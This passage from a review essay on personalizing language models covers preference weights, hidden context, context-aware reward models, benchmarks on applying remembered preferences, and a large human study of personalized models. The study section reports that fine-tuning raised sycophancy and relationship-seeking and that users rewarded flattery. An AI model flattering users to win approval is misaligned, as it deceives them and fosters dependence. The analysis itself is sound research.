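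The method uses a list of 42 attributes, such as concise or empathetic. For each of a person's past choices, it stores the three attributes that best explain the choice. When a new request arrives, it finds the most similar past request and adds that request's attributes to the prompt. Drift, the main competing method, gives each person one fixed vector of attribute weights. The table shows both methods' held-out pairwise accuracy on PRISM.

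| Underlying model | Drift, one weight vector per person | EXACT, attributes matched to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 59.0% | 66.6% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 61.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 56.2% | 66.4% |

The test behind these apparently large gains has two weaknesses. Yu and colleagues split each person's comparisons at random, and PRISM contains several comparisons for the same prompt, so a test comparison can share its prompt, and even its winning response, with one that the method has already stored. Each sample also had only ten people with about 20 comparisons each, which leaves about 40 in total for testing. Chance alone should move the accuracy by 7 or 8 points between samples of this size, yet the reported standard deviations are at most 1 point. Chen and Zheng, who tested on whole conversations that their models had not seen, gained at most 0.13 points from any information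 about the person.

Studies of assistants and interfaces offer some evidence that people disagree about what fits. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), participants saw 40 everyday situations, each with two assistant responses, and picked the one that "feels more appropriate". They often cared about the same broad dimensions, such as timing and how much the assistant does on its own, but differed in which direction they preferred. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) found the same for app designs, where some people welcomed images as an aid and others rejected them as a distraction. The qualities people mentioned also depended on the comparison. For example, font readability came up more for a reading app.

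Fixed weights can represent people who want opposite things, because a weight can be negative. They run into difficulty only if one person's preference changes direction between situations in a way that another's doesn't. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) comes closest to testing this, because its participants did several tasks. How they felt about being asked questions depended more on the person than on the task, which favors fixed weights. But the researchers found no interface preferences that were stable and specific enough to reuse. They had little chance of finding any, because participants almost never faced the same decision twice in their three sessions.

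### What pooled training does when the situation is missing

Requests often leave out information that affects which response people prefer. "Write a few lines for Sam" could be for a birthday or a funeral. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model **hidden context**, including the situation, who is choosing, and the annotator's instructions.

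They prove that ordinary preference training, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, ranks responses by their **Borda count**, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Suppose 60% of the people who ask for lines for Sam are writing for a birthday and rank three replies A, B, C. The other 40% are writing for a funeral and rank them B, C, A. If the data contain only A and B, A wins 60% of the time and gets the higher reward. If C is added, A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. Training then ranks B above A, although no one's preferences have changed.

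Borda count also ignores how much each choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of them from high-income families. The high-income applicants would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training on everyone's choices makes the chatbot mention it less. If skipping the information is worth 1 point to 80% of users and reading it is worth 10 points to the other 20%, training still favors skipping it, even though the average gain is 0.8 points from skipping and 2 from reading. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

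One way to detect hidden context is to train a reward model that predicts a range of possible values for each response instead of a single number, then calculate how much of the variation in value the visible text explains. On HH, Anthropic's dataset, the share was 89% for the helpfulness comparisons, 77% for the harmlessness comparisons and 53% for the two combined. The lower combined share shows that mixing two labeling instructions hid information that affected the preferences. A second version of the method gave lower shares of 63%, 53% and 41%, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages. The method also doesn't identify the hidden context, which could be the task, the person or random inconsistency.

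### Telling the model about the situation

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) propose to state the context of a request first and then predict which response is preferred in that context. They prove that the error of this procedure is no greater than the sum of two errors, one from guessing the wrong context and one from misjudging the responses once the context is known. A more specific context makes the responses easier to judge but is harder to guess. At the extreme, the context could name the preferred response, and guessing the context would be as hard as writing the answer.

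The test of the second step uses more than 20,000 examples, written by GPT-4 Turbo, in which the context reverses which response is preferred. One request is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class should get the response with nutritional facts and history, while a student in a business competition should get the one on economics. In a small check, people agreed with at least 95% of the labels.

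| Model | No context | One-sentence criterion | Description of the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 51.8% | 67.9% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral, 7B, trained on such examples | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

Accuracy without context is about 50% by design. The rest of the table shows that a reward model can learn to score the same response differently in different situations, which the recoding reply requires. The examples are deliberately easy, and a language model wrote them.

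Pitis and colleagues also tested whether one description of a user could serve many requests. They wrote five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose on behalf of each user. Their trained model matched 53% of these choices without a profile, 80% with it, and 76% with a profile that GPT-4 Turbo had inferred from 32 of the user's choices. Like a weight vector, a written profile stays the same from one request to the next, but a model can interpret it differently for each request. For example, "plain-spoken, but formal with strangers" can guide many kinds of letters without a separate list of weights for each. The experiment did not test whether real people are as consistent as a language model following a profile.

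### Reward models and assistants in 2026

The scorers that developers use adapt less well to the request. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 tasks. Each task has four responses that differ in style, such as formality or technical detail, and four prompts, each written to suit one response. In the task on "armed robbery", one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to give at a safety workshop for teenagers. The best model picked the fitting response 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

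That model, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, was also unstable. When Zhou and Li reworded a prompt without changing what it asked for, the model kept the same ranking of the four responses in only 16% of cases. A much smaller reward model from the Skywork family, which LoRe also builds on, scored almost the same and kept its ranking in 58%. Since the prompts state what the user wants, these failures don't come from not knowing the user's tastes. A "fitting humor" dimension derived from such a scorer would be unreliable even if everyone agreed on what fits.

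Assistants that remember a user's tastes have a similar weakness. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the stored preferences of invented users, such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname, and asked them to write formal messages. Jokes suit everyday chat but not a letter asking a court clerk for more time. The table shows how often four of the models followed preferences that suited the message, and how often they followed ones that didn't. For the last column, the prompt also told the models to leave out unsuitable preferences.

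| Model | Followed a fitting preference | Followed an unfitting preference | The same, after the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 86% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% | 61% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 53% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 41% | 22% |

The instruction helped a great deal and cost at most 4 points on fitting preferences, so the models had partly known what was suitable.

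Newer models still struggle to infer from circumstances whether a preference applies. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair come with the same request, but a remembered preference should guide the answer in only one. Eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, answered both situations suitably in 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs. They followed the preference both times in 71% to 92% of pairs.

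Some of these failures are debatable. One user drinks only hand-poured coffee but has credit only for the self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and visiting another shop later. Another language model, acting as judge, marked this as a failure, though a devoted coffee drinker might prefer the advice.

The way both benchmarks were built favors the recoding reply. Yoon and colleagues removed cases in which judgments might differ between cultures or social groups. Two annotators who checked 200 of Lu and colleagues' pairs agreed 99% of the time on whether the preference applied. The benchmarks therefore contain almost no one like Ben and can't show how common such people are.

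### The other responses on the screen

A choice can also depend on which other responses are on offer. Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, asked people to choose between a Minolta camera at $170 and a better one at $240. Half chose each. A second group could also choose a still better model at $470:

| Camera | Share with two options | Share with three options |
|---|---|---|
| $170 | 50% | 22% |
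| $240 | 50% | 57% |
| $470 | not offered | 21% |

Under the logistic rule, two options that tie should still tie after a third is added, so each of the cheaper cameras should have dropped to about 39%. Instead, most of the loss fell on the cheapest. Groups of people with different but fixed tastes can also break the rule, but they would explain these figures only if nearly everyone who bought the $470 camera otherwise preferred the $170 one to the $240 one. More plausibly, many people like the middle of whatever range they see, which researchers call the **compromise effect**.

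Adding an option that almost nobody wants can make another option more popular. This is called the **attraction effect**. When Simonson and Tversky let people keep $6 or take an elegant Cross pen instead, 36% took the pen. When the experimenters added a second, less attractive pen, 2% chose it, and the share choosing the Cross pen rose to 46%.

PRISM and Community Alignment both show people up to four responses at once, so these effects could influence their data. Someone may choose a 300-word reply over replies of 100 and 900 words because it is in the middle, even if 300 words is not their ideal length. Offering 300, 900 and 2,700 words would separate the two explanations, since someone with a fixed ideal of 300 would still choose it. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, each set included a balanced answer between two opposite ones. The compromise effect might have led more people to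 choose the balanced answer, placing more of them near the middle of the scale than their values warrant.

For training, researchers commonly convert one choice among four responses into three comparisons, with the winner beating each of the others. If the choice depended on the whole set, a person shown only two responses at a time might choose differently in some of these comparisons. Most chatbot users see only one reply.

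The size of the effect for chatbot replies is unknown. People could easily compare the cameras by price and quality, but two paragraphs are harder to judge this way. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) found that the attraction effect largely vanished when people saw pictures of the options or sampled them instead of reading numbers. Reading a reply is more like sampling an option than reading numbers about it. A direct test would show different people the same two replies alongside different third replies.

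### Whether preferences exist before the question

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), which Yu and colleagues cite in support of their method, the psychologist Paul Slovic drew a broader conclusion from findings like these. He argued that people often form a preference only when asked, and that the way of asking affects it. The main evidence comes from experiments that he and Sarah Lichtenstein began publishing in the early 1970s. Many people chose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but demanded a higher price for selling the second. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiments in 1979, hoping to discredit the result, and found it again.

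If Slovic is right, a fitted weight vector depends on both the person and how they were asked. Sliders, ratings out of 100 and choices among four replies might each produce different weights for the same person, none of them the true ones. Preferences could still be predictable. The camera buyers' liking for the middle option was regular enough to forecast, and a model could take the set of options as an input along with the request.

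Critics accept the experimental results but doubt that they describe people's settled tastes. Plott later proposed that people have stable preferences and discover them through practice, feedback and real consequences. On this view, odd choices come from unfamiliar tasks, such as choosing between bets, which most people rarely do. Simonson, whose own experiments had supported the idea that people construct preferences when asked, argued in 2008 that researchers had taken it too far. In his view, people can have lasting dispositions even toward things they haven't tried, and a new product may reveal a liking they already had.

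If people are discovering their tastes, their choices should become steadier with experience, and weights from later sessions should be better guides than earlier ones. Their choices should keep changing with the wording and the alternatives, even with practice, if they are instead constructing their tastes as they choose. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues cannot show which account is right, because five sessions within two weeks are too few to show which changes would last, and the participants never saw the consequences of their choices. Regular chatbot users do see what they get, so their later choices would be a better test of Plott's view.

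## An experiment with people using models adapted to them

Studies of personal weights on existing datasets test whether a fitted model can predict choices people have already made, but not whether people prefer a model adapted to them. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 530 of the 1,500 people whose ratings make up PRISM. They returned in September 2025, about 22 months after the original study. They came from 52 countries, and each talked with four models without knowing which was which.

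### Ten weights for each person

The four models differed in what they knew about the participant:

- The *generic* model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, as Meta released it.
- The *prompted* model was a Llama model that received a description of the participant with each request. For some participants the description contained only demographic facts, and for others it also contained their own written wishes and a profile that GPT-4o had composed from their PRISM data. Half the participants got a version with 70 billion parameters.
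- The *pooled* model was the generic model after further training on all PRISM participants' preferences together.
- The *personalized* model had the same further training, but it also learned an embedding for each participant.

The embedding is a block of numbers that the model reads before the request, as if it were ten additional words. Instead of learning each block from scratch, the method builds it from ten components that all users share:

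eᵢ = Σₖ wᵢₖ Vₖ

Here V₁ to V₁₀ are the shared components, and wᵢₖ is the weight of user i on component k, so ten numbers describe each person. Training fits the components, the weights and the language model together. Half of the training objective uses a generic embedding in place of the person's own, so that the model also learns what people have in common.

The experiment therefore tests a low-dimensional account of users that is more flexible than the fixed-weight model. The components are not reward axes, and the language model receives the embedding together with the request, so the same ten numbers can affect a poem and an answer to a tax question differently. Because every participant got the version with ten components, the experiment can't show whether three would have worked as well or fifty would have worked better.

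Each participant did four rounds: one on any subject, one on their values, one on a controversial subject and one on their emotional wellbeing, which PRISM did not include. In each round, the participant wrote an opening message, saw a reply from each of four models and chose a favorite. They then talked with all four side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each from 0 to 100, and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription.

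### What participants preferred

| Measure | Generic | Prompted | Pooled | Personalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite after one reply | 22.0% | 17.7% | 28.5% | 31.8% |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation, relative to generic | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Rating, relative to generic (points out of 100) | 0 | −3.6 | +4.3 | +5.8 |
| Weekly payment, relative to generic | 0 | −$0.22 | +$0.33 | +$0.43 |

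Both fine-tuned models clearly beat the generic one on the new subject as well as the three familiar ones. Most of the improvement came from training on everyone's preferences. The personalized model's rating was 1.46 points higher than the pooled model's, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.8. The standard deviation of one person's ratings is typically about 22 points, so the difference is about 0.07 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues estimated from the full rankings that the personalized model would beat the pooled one 51% of the time, with an interval of 49% to 53%.

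Technical failures make the difference in ratings less certain. About 6.7% of conversations contained an error message in place of a reply, and the pooled model failed more often than the others. Participants rated a model about 55 points lower when its first reply failed. The 1.46-point gap comes from an analysis that adjusts for such failures. The gap falls to about 0.9 points if we instead drop the affected conversations, to 0.7 if we drop every round with a failure, and to 0.4 if we drop every participant who encountered one. The standard error is about 0.7, so none of these three smaller gaps is distinguishable from zero.

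The personalized model's lead after the first reply is more robust. Its odds of being the favorite were about 11% higher than the pooled model's, and about 13% higher among participants who encountered no failures. But the evidence is borderline, with a p-value of 0.045, or 0.054 after correction for multiple comparisons.

Even a solid lead for the personalized model would not prove that the ten weights captured individual tastes. The two models were also trained differently, so the personalized one might have been slightly better for everyone. Giving some participants a model with a stranger's embedding would have distinguished between these explanations, but this was not one of the four models tested.

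### Longer and more agreeable replies

Kirk and colleagues told every model to answer in about 50 words, but first replies averaged 262 characters for the prompted model, 306 for the generic one, and 355 for both fine-tuned models. The odds that a participant chose a reply rose by 57% with each additional 100 characters. At that rate, the fine-tuned models' 49 extra characters would raise their odds of being chosen over the generic model by about 25%.

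Reply length accounts for most of the pooled model's early advantage. When the analysis includes length, its odds of being the first favorite fall from 1.31 times the generic model's to 1.02, while the prompted model's rise from 0.80 to 0.98. Participants had apparently penalized the prompted model for being brief, not for using their profiles. Chen and Zheng found a shared preference for longer answers in PRISM's ratings, and training on PRISM had made replies longer.

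*UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of personalization in longer conversations, reports a similar pattern. The more an assistant shortened its replies when given a user profile, the less evaluators preferred those replies, with a correlation of 0.96. GPT-5.5 was the only assistant that did not systematically shorten its replies, and the only one that benefited from profiles for every type of user.

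After adjustment for length, the personalized model kept an advantage over the generic one, which Kirk and colleagues take as a sign that individual adaptation does more than lengthen replies. But the relevant comparison is with the pooled model, and in the final ranking the personalized and pooled models had the same odds of coming first, 1.19 times the generic model's. The personalized model did have a small lead over the pooled model after the first reply, which length can't explain because their replies were about equally long.

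The researchers also had GPT-5.4 score every conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits. Sycophancy means excessive agreement and flattery. Relationship-seeking means acting as a friend rather than a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences. The table shows how much fine-tuning changed each trait and how the trait related to ratings among replies of similar length. The last column is the product of these two numbers.

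| Trait | Change from fine-tuning | Change in rating per point of the trait | Implied change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.9 | +2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.3 | +1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | about 0 | about 0 |

On average, participants rated the fine-tuned models about 7 points higher than the other two models, so these traits could account for more than half of the difference. Concrete, tailored content helped most, but participants also rewarded flattery. These are correlations, and replies that GPT-5.4 scored as sycophantic may have been better in other ways. GPT-5.4 scored the replies consistently when it repeated the task, but people might have disagreed with it about which ones were flattering.

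### What people reward and what serves them

A rating given after a few minutes measures how much a person liked a conversation, not whether it was good for them. Kirk and colleagues warn that training on such ratings can create a cycle in which people reward agreeable replies, training makes the model more agreeable, and the next round of ratings comes from conversations with that model. They cite a 2026 experiment in *Science* in which sycophantic AI reduced people's intentions to act for the benefit of others and made them more dependent on it.

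The same cycle may operate within a conversation. In longer conversations with the fine-tuned models, participants became slightly more flattering after the model flattered them, and the model became more flattering after participants flattered it. PRISM-X shows what people reward, but it did not follow participants afterwards, so it does not show what harm results.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, covered a longer period. In it, 992 people discussed relationship advice with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot with no personal information, one that received summaries of earlier conversations, or one that received a description based on a survey. People's views of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly because of repeated use, not personalization.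 But personalization affected how people sought advice and what they disclosed.

Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier trial in which access to past conversations had no effect on how engaging or likeable people found a chatbot, but made them more likely to see it as a friend. Personalization could therefore affect people's behavior more than their ratings, and a weight vector fitted to ratings would then miss some of its effects.

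This makes it unclear which weights a steerable model should use. Someone might reward flattery in every rating and still complain, like some of the people in Anthropic's interviews, that AI is too agreeable. A developer could keep sycophancy below a limit for everyone, with the kind of constraint that Agnihotri and colleagues propose, but would need more than ratings to set that limit.

### Wishes that lasted two years

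In 2023, PRISM participants described in their own words how an AI should behave. Kirk and colleagues later showed the returning participants their descriptions, and 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that these still represented their preferences. When invited to edit the text, 46.8% did, mostly making small changes. Between the two studies, the share who used language models every day rose from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19.4% to 2.1%.

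The researchers also sorted the wishes into 20 groups and compared the two years. Only the wish for guidance tailored to the user became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants.

This is good evidence that general wishes last even as people gain experience, but weaker evidence that weights last. People can easily agree with their own earlier statements, and those who come back for a second study may be steadier than those who don't. Someone can also keep wishing for honesty or politeness while changing their view of which replies are honest or polite. In PRISM, people's stated priorities hardly predicted which features raised their ratings, so stable wishes don't imply stable ratings.

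Participants were more comfortable with personalization that relies on such explicit statements. On a 100-point scale of acceptability, methods that learn from stated preferences or ratings averaged 74.2, compared with 52.5 for methods that use demographics, chat history, psychological traits or physical reactions.

Kirk and colleagues also measured how consistent people's judgments were. They turned each participant's four ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the participant had given directly. The two rankings had the same top model in 68.8% of rounds, compared with the 25% expected by chance with four models.

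This figure compares the rankings and ratings that participants gave the same four conversations within minutes, so it does not measure stability over time. Disagreement came from the way of asking or from carelessness, not from a change in taste. The figure is also not comparable to the 68.0% from the study in which ten people judged the same pairs three days apart, where chance was 50%. The comparable number is the share of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, which was about 78%. Testing stability over time would have meant showing participants their 2023 conversations again and asking for new ratings.

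### Simulated participants in the same experiment

Researchers often test personalization on simulated users, so Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. GPT-4o received the participant's demographics, their description of their values, and their wishes for an AI. When it ranked the models after reading the participant's real conversations, it picked the participant's favorite 40.1% of the time, well below the 68.8% agreement between people's own rankings and ratings. When it held its own conversations instead, this fell to 32.3%.

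The simulation was much better at predicting averages. Its estimates of the four models' overall strength correlated with the human ones at 0.98 or higher. But the version that read the real conversations ranked the pooled model above the personalized one, reversing the small difference the experiment was meant to measure.

The order in which GPT-4o saw the models also affected its rankings. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first model best in 44.9% of rounds and the last model best in 7.2%, while people's choices were spread nearly evenly across positions. Simulated users can apparently show whether a training method helps people in general, but not whether the method has learned what a particular person likes.

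### Smaller experiments with larger gains

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports a better result for a low-dimensional method. Each of 28 volunteers compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. The system used the first 15 choices to learn that person's preferences over a set of shared features. For the other 15 prompts, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of that answer adapted to the volunteer. Volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with an interval of 57.4% to 76.6%.

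Fifteen choices may therefore be enough to improve on a strong general model. But the test did not include answers adapted to the average volunteer, so we don't know how much of the gain came from adapting to each person. In PRISM-X, the personalized model would have beaten the generic one in 59% of comparisons, and the pooled model would have beaten the generic one in 58%, which suggests that personalization added little.

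The same limitation applies to *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, which tested an assistant that offers help without being asked. Participants preferred its personalized response to a non-personalized one in 62% of comparisons. It is unclear whether a response designed for the typical participant would have done as well.

### Why the personal gain was so small

The most direct explanation is that people differ little in ways that affect their choices. The pooled model's success fits this, since training on people with conflicting wishes did not make it worse for them on average. Personal weights also failed to improve predictions on PRISM and Community Alignment, which fits too. But a small gain and the flat accuracy curve on Community Alignment are also compatible with many small differences between people.

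Too few ratings per person could also explain the small gain. The method had to set ten weights from each person's PRISM ratings, which Chen and Zheng found too few to measure even one weight reliably. If so, the personalized model should have a larger lead among people who gave more ratings. PRISM is a poor test of this, because most participants held the same number of conversations, six.

An 8-billion-parameter model may also be too small to express what it learned about a person. Participants rated the personalized model only 1.45 points higher than the pooled one when asked how likely it was to know their preferences, so its replies evidently did not feel much more personal. A larger model did not help in the prompted condition, where participants rated the 70-billion-parameter version about 6 points lower than the smaller one. However, that model received a written description instead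 of a learned embedding, and Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with the strongest models. An easy check would be to give the personalized model the same request with many different people's embeddings and measure how much its replies change. If they hardly change, the experiment provides little evidence about people's tastes.

Kirk and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the pooled model was already partly personalized. People with different tastes tend to ask different things. A model trained on everyone's choices can learn to answer a question about prayer the way people who ask about prayer prefer, without knowing who is asking. If the returning participants raised the same subjects in the same style as in 2023, their requests contained much of the information that the embedding would have added. Personal weights would then matter most when people with different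 tastes send the same request.

Short conversations could also hide differences. Participants divided a few minutes between four models, and replies of about 50 words leave little room to vary depth or formatting, which Movva and colleagues found to be the most divisive preference. Some preferences also emerge only with use, such as a dislike of a cheerful tone. The five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues found no large effect of personalization on how useful people thought the chatbot was, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But they designed the trial to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, about four times the personal gain in PRISM-X, and it covered only relationship advice.
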